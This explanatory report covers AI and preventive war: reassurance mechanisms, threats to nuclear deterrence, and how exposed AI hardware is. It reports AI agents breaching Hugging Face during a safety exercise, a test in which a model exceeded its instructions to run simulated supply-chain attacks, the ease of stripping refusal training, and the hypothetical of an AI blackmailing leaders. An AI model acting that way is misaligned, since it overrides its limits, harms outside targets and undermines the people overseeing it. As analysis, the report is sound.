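Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive leading state would gain 50 from trampling the lagging state, that a restrained one would gain nothing, and that either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The lagging state cannot tell which kind it faces, and it will attack unless the leading state convincingly signals restraint.

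One way a leader could try to show restraint is to bear a sunk cost, which it incurs immediately whatever it does later. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 70, because it would both avoid the war and be able to take advantage of its rival. The aggressive leader would therefore accept any cost that the restrained leader would, so accepting the cost doesn't show that a leader is restrained. Costs spread over instalments fail for the same reason if the leader must bear them whatever it does.

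A leader can instead tie its hands by making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, usually damage to its government's reputation. If an aggressive leader would gain 50 by trampling, a penalty of 30 would still leave it with a gain of 20. With a penalty above 50 it would keep its word, and the lagging state would not need to know what kind of leader it was dealing with. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation would be nearly large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and foreign governments would have little leverage left.

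The leader could also hand over something valuable that it would get back only if it behaved well. Such a deposit could deter it even if no one disapproved of its behavior. But the deposit must be worth more than the leader would gain by trampling others. A deposit of 60 would be enough if that gain were 50, but not if AI raised it to 500.

A state's intentions can change, as can the stakes. The standard models assume that a state is either restrained or aggressive throughout, but governments lose elections and leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest call such a change in intentions a type shift. They add that adversaries may expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach, since no official has ever held that much power.

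### Making trampling impossible

A leader could avoid these problems if it could completely give up the option of trampling. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build AI systems that could not design new superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or they might build the kind of system Delaney wants to investigate, which would refuse to help even its own government do these things.

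Nobody can yet do either reliably. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Even if the United States succeeded, its adversaries would have to verify this and check that it had no other systems in secret data centres.

A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that the military could turn into weapons. To prevent that, developers might have to block much useful research. A trustworthy system might also help build an untrustworthy successor. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help build its successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve and possibly dangerous, since developers may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents,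 and someone could use the same technique to lock in bad goals.

### Steps that need no new technology

Some weaker measures are available now. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. It could require audits whenever an agency removed that provision from a system it used. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, though foreign governments may not notice that record, and the officials may act differently once they have far more power.

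Most of these steps concern the government, but private companies build the systems. Patell and Guest reply that the military already buys AI from those companies and that foreign governments may not see much difference between the companies and the state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning a nuclear or non-nuclear attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter because an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 consultation bill, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. Congress could also tighten the exceptions to the notification rules for covert operations.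 A president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but may tell only eight members in extraordinary circumstances, or delay notification and explain later.

The United States could also limit the secrecy around Special Access Programs, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive technology. But a new rule for AI-derived weapons might lead other governments to conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons.

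Diplomacy requires little sacrifice and proves little, as Patell and Guest accept. Its main uses are to negotiate stronger commitments and to find out whether the other side believes them. Regular talks also let a government renew its assurances, which gives the other side some evidence that the government's aims have not changed. Patell and Guest think no single measure of this kind would be enough, but several together might be.

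### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three more drastic mechanisms, which they call speculative. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it abused its power. Money would work badly because the United States would be free to attack once it got the money back. AI chips might work better. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States misbehaved. A state with a decisive advantage might try to take the chips by force, but it would then have to strike the host and its main adversary at the same time.

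Active shields are weapons that can be used only in defence. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, because otherwise the remaining weapons could still be used to attack other countries. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack must also be able to detect one. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that shuts down when it enters a particular country's airspace only has to track its own location, which is easier to build and to agree on.

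Under automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if one party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. An automatic penalty is harder to evade, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

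Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and far from obvious that it should. They have in mind a future in which preventive war looks likely and milder measures have failed.

### Making states harder to dominate

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, gives promises a smaller role. In his plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. He accepts that there is too little trust for these promises to solve the problem. He would combine them with better intelligence on both countries' progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which ranges from dispersed data centres and stronger cybersecurity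 to preparing society to function through disruption.

His plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear. In that case, no single moment would give one state absolute dominance. He thinks terrorists using AI and systems escaping control are greater dangers than a sudden shift of power. If superintelligence arrives faster than he expects, promises and resilience would have to achieve much more than his plan assumes.

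Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on a forecast. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller draw on what kept the superpower rivalry stable during the Cold War.

RAND's advice to harden data centres would make an attack on the leader less likely to succeed. Resilience in the lagging state would also help, because that state would have less to lose by waiting. In the first section's example, peace was the better choice for a lagging state that expected to keep at least about a 44% chance of winning a later war. Resilience could keep its chance above that level without any promise from the leader. Both proposals are mainly advice to the United States, but they might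 do the most for peace if China or Russia followed them. If so, an American government that wanted to avoid a preventive attack would have reason to welcome some of its rivals' defences.

### A cartel to make military AI recognisable

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, doubt that states could negotiate limits on AI itself. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other weapons, but inspectors of an advanced AI model might have to see algorithms and data that would expose military and commercial secrets.

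One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" whose members would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its rules might require a cryptographic mark in every military system, special chips, or development on isolated networks. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards. States have used policy to create such distinctions before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

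Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from markets. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when staying out could have cost it up to $600 million a year.

The cartel would do more to reduce suspicion about ordinary weapons than to reduce fear of superintelligence, because a general-purpose model in a commercial data centre could make its owner dominant without being marked as military. Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if reaching AGI first did not give a state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time. If they are wrong, the incentive to cheat could be too strong for any state to join.

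### Shared benefits and joint projects

A leading state could also give its rivals more to gain from peace. In the same example, attacking was worth 4 to a lagging state with little hope of winning later, and peace was worth 1. If the leader could guarantee it a third of the future, worth 3, peace would be worth 4, the same as attacking.

A promise to share future wealth depends on the leader's goodwill, whereas technology already handed over is hard to take back. Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, suggests that American and Chinese companies might develop some AI together. Even an international project without China might reassure Chinese leaders if they expected America's allies to have a moderating influence. Mueller finds that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. He also warns that sharing technology may make a rival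 less suspicious but better able to attack.

The promises differ in how well they would hold.

| Measure | Could rivals check it? | Would it survive a change of government? | Would it bind a state with a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge not to trample | They could not test it in advance | Only if the successor agreed | Hardly |
| Law requiring consultation before a first strike | Yes, except for secret operations | Until Congress repealed it | Only if the president obeyed it |
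| Respect for sovereignty trained into AI | Not reliably today | A successor could retrain the systems | Only if nobody could remove it or build AI without it |
| Chips held abroad | Yes | Yes, while the host controlled them | Only if the state needed them and could not seize them |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Perhaps, with inspections | Yes, unless someone rebuilt them | Yes, if they made up most of the arsenal |
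| Technology already shared | Yes, by using it | Yes | Partly, because it would shrink the advantage |

The promises that are easiest for a leading state to make are also the ones it could most easily break once dominant. The most durable measures would limit what the leader can do to other states, or reduce its lead, rather than rely on its intentions. This kind of restraint is hard to tell apart from preserving a balance of power, which Patell and Guest treat as a separate strategy.

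### Cheap talk and the cost of holding back

Critics can object that an aggressive leader would make the same promises, and Patell and Guest concede this for private assurances and sunk costs. They propose combining words with penalties and aiming for enough reassurance to prevent an attack, which may be much less than complete trust. Past behaviour limits how much any signal can achieve. Mueller notes that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences will look for actions that confirm their suspicions. Rivals will probably notice if a government promises restraint while its officials talk of winning the AI race.

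Restraint may also cause the leader to lose its lead. This is a weak objection to pledges and consultation laws, which need not slow research, but a strong one to sharing technology or removing capabilities from AI systems. A rival that accepted the benefits and kept racing might end up ahead, and the United States would then need from that rival the kind of promises it had been giving. Mazarr's plan therefore includes continued investment in AI. Patell and Guest leave open how two countries might bind themselves together.

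Advocates of restraint tell critics who see it as a concession that its purpose is to protect the United States from a war that would do the country severe harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that made the standoff more stable over forces better suited to winning. Advocates worry that a country able to bind itself might also be pressured to accept unreasonable demands, but a government could refuse those demands and still promise not to destroy anyone.

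### How far the United States and China have gone

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with accidents and attacks involving AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that broke into computers in either country might trigger a warning. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise. If such agents broke into a Chinese government network, a prompt explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking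 the accident for sabotage. But Triolo said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Officials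 had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It was unclear in the following days whether officials had also held a separate session of the dialogue or whether the leaders' meeting had replaced it.

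A pledge of human control could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but a president could personally order an attack on another country without breaking it. Neither government has publicly bound itself in the ways that Patell and Guest describe. The rivalry over chips also continued, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported new American restrictions only days before the summit. At the summit, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has about two years left in office, and Beijing has no such assurance from his successor.

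## Whether AI could give one state power over nuclear-armed rivals

The argument that lagging states will use force assumes that superintelligence could disempower even a country with nuclear weapons. But such a country can protect itself without winning a war, as long as it can destroy some of the attacker's cities in return. According to a LawAI commentary, the winner of the race to AGI will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence stays intact; if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because nuclear states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

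### The disagreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberattack that suddenly disabled a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome the deterrents too. They describe several ways AI might give a state a strategic monopoly, but do not say how likely any of them is.

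Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness, he says superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could use them. His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win without finding every Iraqi missile, and it struggled greatly to find the mobile ones.

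James Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, takes the opposite view in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his 2025 essay in the Perry World House and RAND collection. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own.

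Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and no state cares more than one about to lose its independence. AI would change this only if it gave a state either the ability to disarm its rival in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence against retaliation.

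### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

States protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers were weakening these protections against counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. According to their policy brief for International Security, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

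Suppose that an attacker sends two warheads against each of 200 silos, and that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If each warhead had a 9% chance of destroying its silo, about 166 silos would survive. At 90%, only about two would survive, but the chance that none did would be just 13%. The attacker would have destroyed 99% of the force and would probably still face retaliation. In reality, failures would not be independent, and the victim might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

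Hidden forces are harder to attack because the attacker must find them first. AI could help find them by combining weak signals from many sensors, none of which would reveal a submarine or a mobile launcher by itself. It could also speed up the invention of better sensors. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, while the United States would still be introducing a class of submarines designed for the old pace. The paper also mentions research on superconductors, which might one day make magnetic detection of submarines more practical, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

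Lieber and Press note that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, so submarines are not inherently safe. But Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think America's own missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. This matters for AI because a tracking method that works against a small or noisy fleet might fail against the quietest submarines in a large ocean. Lieber and Press think strong states can still protect their arsenals, while weaker ones will struggle. If so, AI might threaten North Korea's or Pakistan's deterrent long before America's or China's.

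The likely countermeasures are to move forces more often and less predictably, add decoys, keep submarines in better protected waters and build more kinds of weapon. Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. The defender can also keep making the problem harder, and AI would help by designing decoys and deception. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think that AGI might make nuclear forces more likely to survive in some respects.

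An attacker must also destroy everything it has found, almost simultaneously, with equipment it has never used together in a real war. Fearon regards the lack of testing as a basic obstacle. An AI system could run vast numbers of simulations, but they would all rest on assumptions about how the enemy's forces and officers would behave. If the system calculated a 98% chance of success, a president would have no good way to check the figure.

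### Missile defence

An attacker that could not destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons might hope to shoot down the rest. AI could improve missile tracking and help distinguish warheads from decoys. Aschenbrenner adds that automated factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies intercepted most of about 300 missiles. That result is encouraging for defence against conventional weapons, but a nuclear defence that let through even one missile in a hundred would fail to protect a city.

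A first strike and a missile defence are more dangerous together. If a first strike left a rival with 20 missiles and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average. If the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would be an 82% chance that none got through. An excellent defence could therefore make up for a mediocre first strike. But the 99% defence would have only about a 13% chance of stopping all of 200 missiles, so a rival could restore its deterrent by ensuring that more of its missiles survived a first strike.

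A rival can also send more missiles, add decoys, use weapons that change course unpredictably or deliver nuclear warheads without missiles. Russia has worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon thinks the physical and engineering obstacles to a perfect defence are even greater than those to a disarming strike. A defence is also hard to build in secret, so rivals have years to respond before it is complete.

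### Attacks on command systems

A nuclear arsenal is useless if nobody can order a launch. An AI system that was very good at finding software flaws might disrupt warning systems or communications, or damage the weapons' own control systems. AI could act fastest through such cyberattacks, since they need no new factories.

The obvious countermeasure is to isolate the most important systems from other networks and keep non-electronic backups. Isolation can't be complete, because orders have to reach submarines and mobile launchers, but strong encryption and printed code tables can protect some of those links. Fearon also points out that disrupting communications disarms a country only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or bring down the government before the other side restored control. Damage to the weapons might last longer, but the attacker would need to be sure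 it had damaged nearly all of them.

An AI system might instead deceive or blackmail the people who give the orders. Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could reliably brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

### Industrial growth

The fourth route is to become so much richer that the rival can't keep up. Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of per cent a year plausible once robots can do most physical work. After a decade, an economy growing by 30% a year would be nearly 14 times its original size, while one growing by 3% would be about a third larger. If the two started equal, the first could then outspend the second by about ten to one.

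AI-driven industrial growth would decide a long conventional war, but a country with a minimally adequate nuclear force could still deter an invasion, as North Korea now deters countries with vastly larger economies. The poorer state can counter its rival's growth by keeping such a force, which costs much less than matching the richer state's whole military. Industrial growth would threaten deterrence mainly by funding the other routes to power over nuclear-armed rivals, and the richer state would have to outspend its rival by enough to overcome the advantages of hiding and dispersing weapons.

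The lagging state could still lose a great deal from its rival's growth. Fearon accepts that AI might help its owner seize or defend territory that a nuclear rival cared about but would not fight a nuclear war over. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. His essay is therefore compatible with something like the subnuclear dominance that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, which could give a lagging state reason to worry even if its survival were safe.

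### What superintelligence might not be able to do

Fearon objects to arguments that assume AI can do anything physics allows. If people can answer every countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AI, no policy could protect anyone. Racing to build AI would make no sense either, since no government could be trusted with such powers. The only rational response would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere. He proposes starting with what even a superintelligence would struggle to do, such as predicting a general's private coin flip or the outcome of a complicated crisis years ahead.

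Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against treating Fearon's list of obstacles as complete. But it is only a reason to think that people would be poor judges of how likely a disarming strike is, not that one is likely.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could threaten mutual assured destruction, and suggests in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, consider several of the same ways AI could undermine deterrence in the 80,000 Hours interview *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction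 (Probably)*. They doubt that AI will end deterrence but don't rule it out.

Fearon's argument is the more convincing one if AI resembles a much improved version of today's systems. It is weaker if a state gains a lead of decades in many technologies before its rivals can respond. Whether such a lead is possible depends on how fast AI speeds up research and how quickly others catch up.

### Why a false belief could be dangerous

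A nuclear state may act on the belief that its deterrent is failing even if the belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would cost a state 100 if it struck first, and also 100 if its rival struck first but left it able to retaliate. The state would gain nothing by striking first, even if it was certain that war was coming. Now suppose that neither side's weapons change, but the state comes to believe that a rival's first strike would disarm it and cost it 150. It would then do better to strike first if it thought the chance of an attack was above two-thirds.

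The rival might see the first state's forces going on alert and put its own on alert too, which would appear to confirm the first state's fears. Fearon considers this mutual fear in a crisis a more likely danger than a leader calmly deciding to attack because AI has improved the odds.

In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that nuclear powers afraid of losing their weapons would move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Precautions such as making forces harder to find would reduce the danger, but others, such as giving more officers authority to launch or planning to fire on the first warning, would increase it. A government in a hurry might choose the riskier precautions because they are quicker and cheaper, which would make its deterrent more dangerous without making it more secure.

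### How an intelligence explosion could widen a lead

Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants in the 2023 survey of AI experts thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. At that pace, a technological gap like the one in the Gulf War would require a lead of two or three years. If research became a hundred times faster, three months might be enough.

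A small gap today is only limited reassurance, as a defender of MAIM noted in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article. Pruet and colleagues argue that the state that is behind has little reason to attack if progress is gradual, but much more if it is abrupt. They also describe a "spiky" AI that is extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and unremarkable at others.

It is unclear whether AI will speed up science that much. Microsoft aims to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Pruet and colleagues contrast this aim with a warning from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the limits of AI, that better predictions could keep researchers attached to wrong theories for longer. There are still few measurements of AI's effect on science, though Pruet and colleagues think the case for a substantial effect is getting stronger.

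### From software to weapons

If AI designed a new weapon or defence, engineers would still have to make prototypes, factories would need materials and machines, and armed forces would have to learn how to use it. Fearon argues that each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things, and that intelligence alone doesn't remove those conflicts. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well the armed forces absorbed it.

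These delays also give the lagging state time to respond. If the leader needed three years to put a new weapon into service, a rival six months behind in AI could have an equivalent design two and a half years before the leader's weapon was ready. The rival might not be able to build the weapon, but it could start on a countermeasure.

Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories could shorten the delays. However, someone would first have to build the robots. He also argues that some advantages might not need factories, since superhuman hacking could disable armed forces before the leader had deployed its AI widely. This second reply is stronger because software can spread in hours, so cyber operations are the most important test of whether a short lead could be decisive.

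### How others could copy the leader

A trained model is a set of files, which a spy can copy. Wildeford and Delaney judged in April 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had also considered American security weak, and expected China to steal the main algorithms unless companies secured their laboratories very soon. He warned that a state that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. His argument that AI could give one state a decisive advantage therefore depends on better security than he thought the leading companies had.

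Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected to copy the results and use them more effectively. A rival might also rediscover the leading country's methods independently. Pruet and colleagues give the example of British intelligence, which invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years until others published the idea. AI could make such rediscoveries more common.

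Copying has limits, however, because a thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. A country with ten times as much compute could run ten times as many automated researchers, though nobody knows whether that would produce discoveries ten times faster or only slightly faster. A stolen model would also become outdated, so in a fast-moving race a thief might need to steal again every few months from a company that was improving its defences.

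### The gap between American and Chinese models

Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025, and Epoch AI also estimates a gap of months. A more recent comparison uses test scores. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, the highest at the time. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which led the models that anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE. The difference of about 12 points cannot easily be converted into months.

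Such comparisons measure how well models do on tests, but not how many copies each country could run, how good its unreleased systems are, or whether its armed forces can use any of them. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring a country's total capacity to run models and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with more chips than its rival might still take longer to redirect them if private companies were using them for other things.

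The gap between the United States and China in AI is also a poor measure of their nuclear forces. China could be a year behind on every AI test and still have missiles that the United States could not find. The two countries could also have equally good models while one had much better submarine sensors.

### What the cyber evidence shows

AI's military relevance is easiest to see in cyber operations. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety framework (*Path to Astra*). It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

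The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, against targets outside its assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, The Next Web reported. The result partly reflects the model's willingness to exceed its instructions, not just its skill. These attacks were simulated, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a real company.

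This is still a long way from disarming a nuclear power. Those tests did not involve isolated military networks, which their operators guard much more closely than a commercial platform, and an attack that works in three runs out of ten is far too unreliable. A disarming attack would have to succeed against many systems at once. If it had a 95% chance against each of ten independent systems, it would succeed against all ten only about 60% of the time. A flaw shared by all the systems would improve those odds, so nuclear states have a reason not to use the same software throughout. Even complete success would leave the weapons intact, and the attacker would have to destroy them before their owners regained control.

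The evidence better supports the possibility of subnuclear dominance, since hospitals, banks and power companies can't isolate themselves as a missile force can. Such dominance may also make crises more dangerous, because a government that suspected someone had compromised its warning system might decide that waiting was too risky. Fearon thinks, however, that doubts about hidden intrusions could make both sides more cautious about starting a complex operation.

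### What would change the assessment

Reliable tracking of quiet submarines across whole oceans would be the clearest sign that AI was weakening deterrence. A navy that could do this would keep it secret, so outsiders might have to infer it from how other nuclear states behaved. If several of them began moving warheads off submarines or building new kinds of delivery systems, that would at least show they were worried. Their worry would be dangerous even if it were mistaken.

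Evidence about speed would be easier to collect. If AI cut the time between designing a weapon and fielding it from a decade to a year, Fearon's argument about delays would be much weaker. It would hold up better if AI produced many more designs but armed forces still took years to adopt them. The gap between American and Chinese models also matters more as AI takes over AI research. If the gap grew from months to years during that period, it would support Aschenbrenner, but if it stayed small, it would suggest that rivals can copy or catch up even when progress is fast.

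In cyber operations, the most telling result would be repeated success against isolated, well-defended networks whose operators also use advanced AI. If defenders with the same models could find and fix most flaws first, the case for a sudden disarming attack would be weaker than Astra's scores suggest. If attackers kept breaking in, nuclear states would have reason to replace parts of their command systems even before anyone had shown that AI could penetrate those systems.

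## How easily chip fabs and data centres can be destroyed

Companies train and run AI on hardware that conventional weapons can destroy. Setting a rival back for long would be harder, because the AI industry is adding chips so quickly that today's chips will soon be a small part of the total. RAND's study treats the length of the delay as the main measure of how well a preventive attack works. In a 2026 model, even a very large attack causes a delay of a few years.

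### Why AI hardware is exposed

Chip production is the most concentrated part of the industry and relies on TSMC and a handful of suppliers. At most about ten plants make and package the chips used for frontier AI. TSMC has a fab in Arizona, but its chips go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. The Arizona fab therefore does not yet give the United States a chip supply independent of Taiwan.

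A lost fab would take years to replace. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in early 2026 that building one takes two to three years. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, and he expected this to add almost nothing to its output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Those figures assume peacetime and a company with all its staff and suppliers. TSMC's customers couldn't quickly move to Samsung or Intel either, because it takes years to get a chip working on another manufacturer's process.

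Data centres are quicker to build than fabs, but satellites can find all except the smaller ones. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) describes them as costly fixed sites that depend on local power, water and data links. One attack can harm every organisation that relies on the site. The world has more than ten thousand data centres, but companies have been putting most of their AI chips into ever larger clusters. If they continue, a few dozen sites could hold most of a country's AI compute.

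Whether a fab or a data centre is the greater loss depends on whether chips or power are scarcer. Wei said that cloud companies, his customers' customers, had told him that a lack of chips was holding them back and that they had arranged their power supplies years earlier. But the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls limited power the most significant constraint on building data centres, and estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. If Wei is right, an attacker would do the most lasting harm by stopping chip production. If power is the bottleneck, a country that lost a data centre might have replacement chips long before it had another site with enough electricity.

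Protection is possible but expensive. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defences among the options, but warns that they may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. The alternative is to accept that some sites will be lost and keep spare capacity elsewhere. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritise spreading data centres out and to treat them as critical infrastructure. American Security Project also recommends backup sites, some hundreds of miles apart, but notes that demand for AI compute already exceeds supply. A company that kept a duplicate cluster idle in case of war would lose research and revenue to competitors that didn't.

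### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack. Brookings reports that AWS confirmed the strikes had damaged the structures and interrupted their power, and that fire suppression systems had then caused water damage. The attack disrupted the services of AWS customers, including banks and payment platforms. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies to be legitimate military targets.

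*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls the March strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. The American Security Project makes the narrower claim that they were the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. In 2024, hackers associated with Ukraine's security service had already claimed that their cyberattack virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russia's military and by energy and telecommunications companies.

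Accounts of Iran's motive differ. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. According to the American Security Project, the Guards struck to find out whether the sites hosted such work. In both accounts, Iran attacked buildings because of what it thought might be running inside them. A government worried about a rival's AI research would have to act on the same kind of suspicion. Vogt and Kollars think Iran also had broader aims, because the strikes punished American companies and their customers in the region and threatened further attacks.

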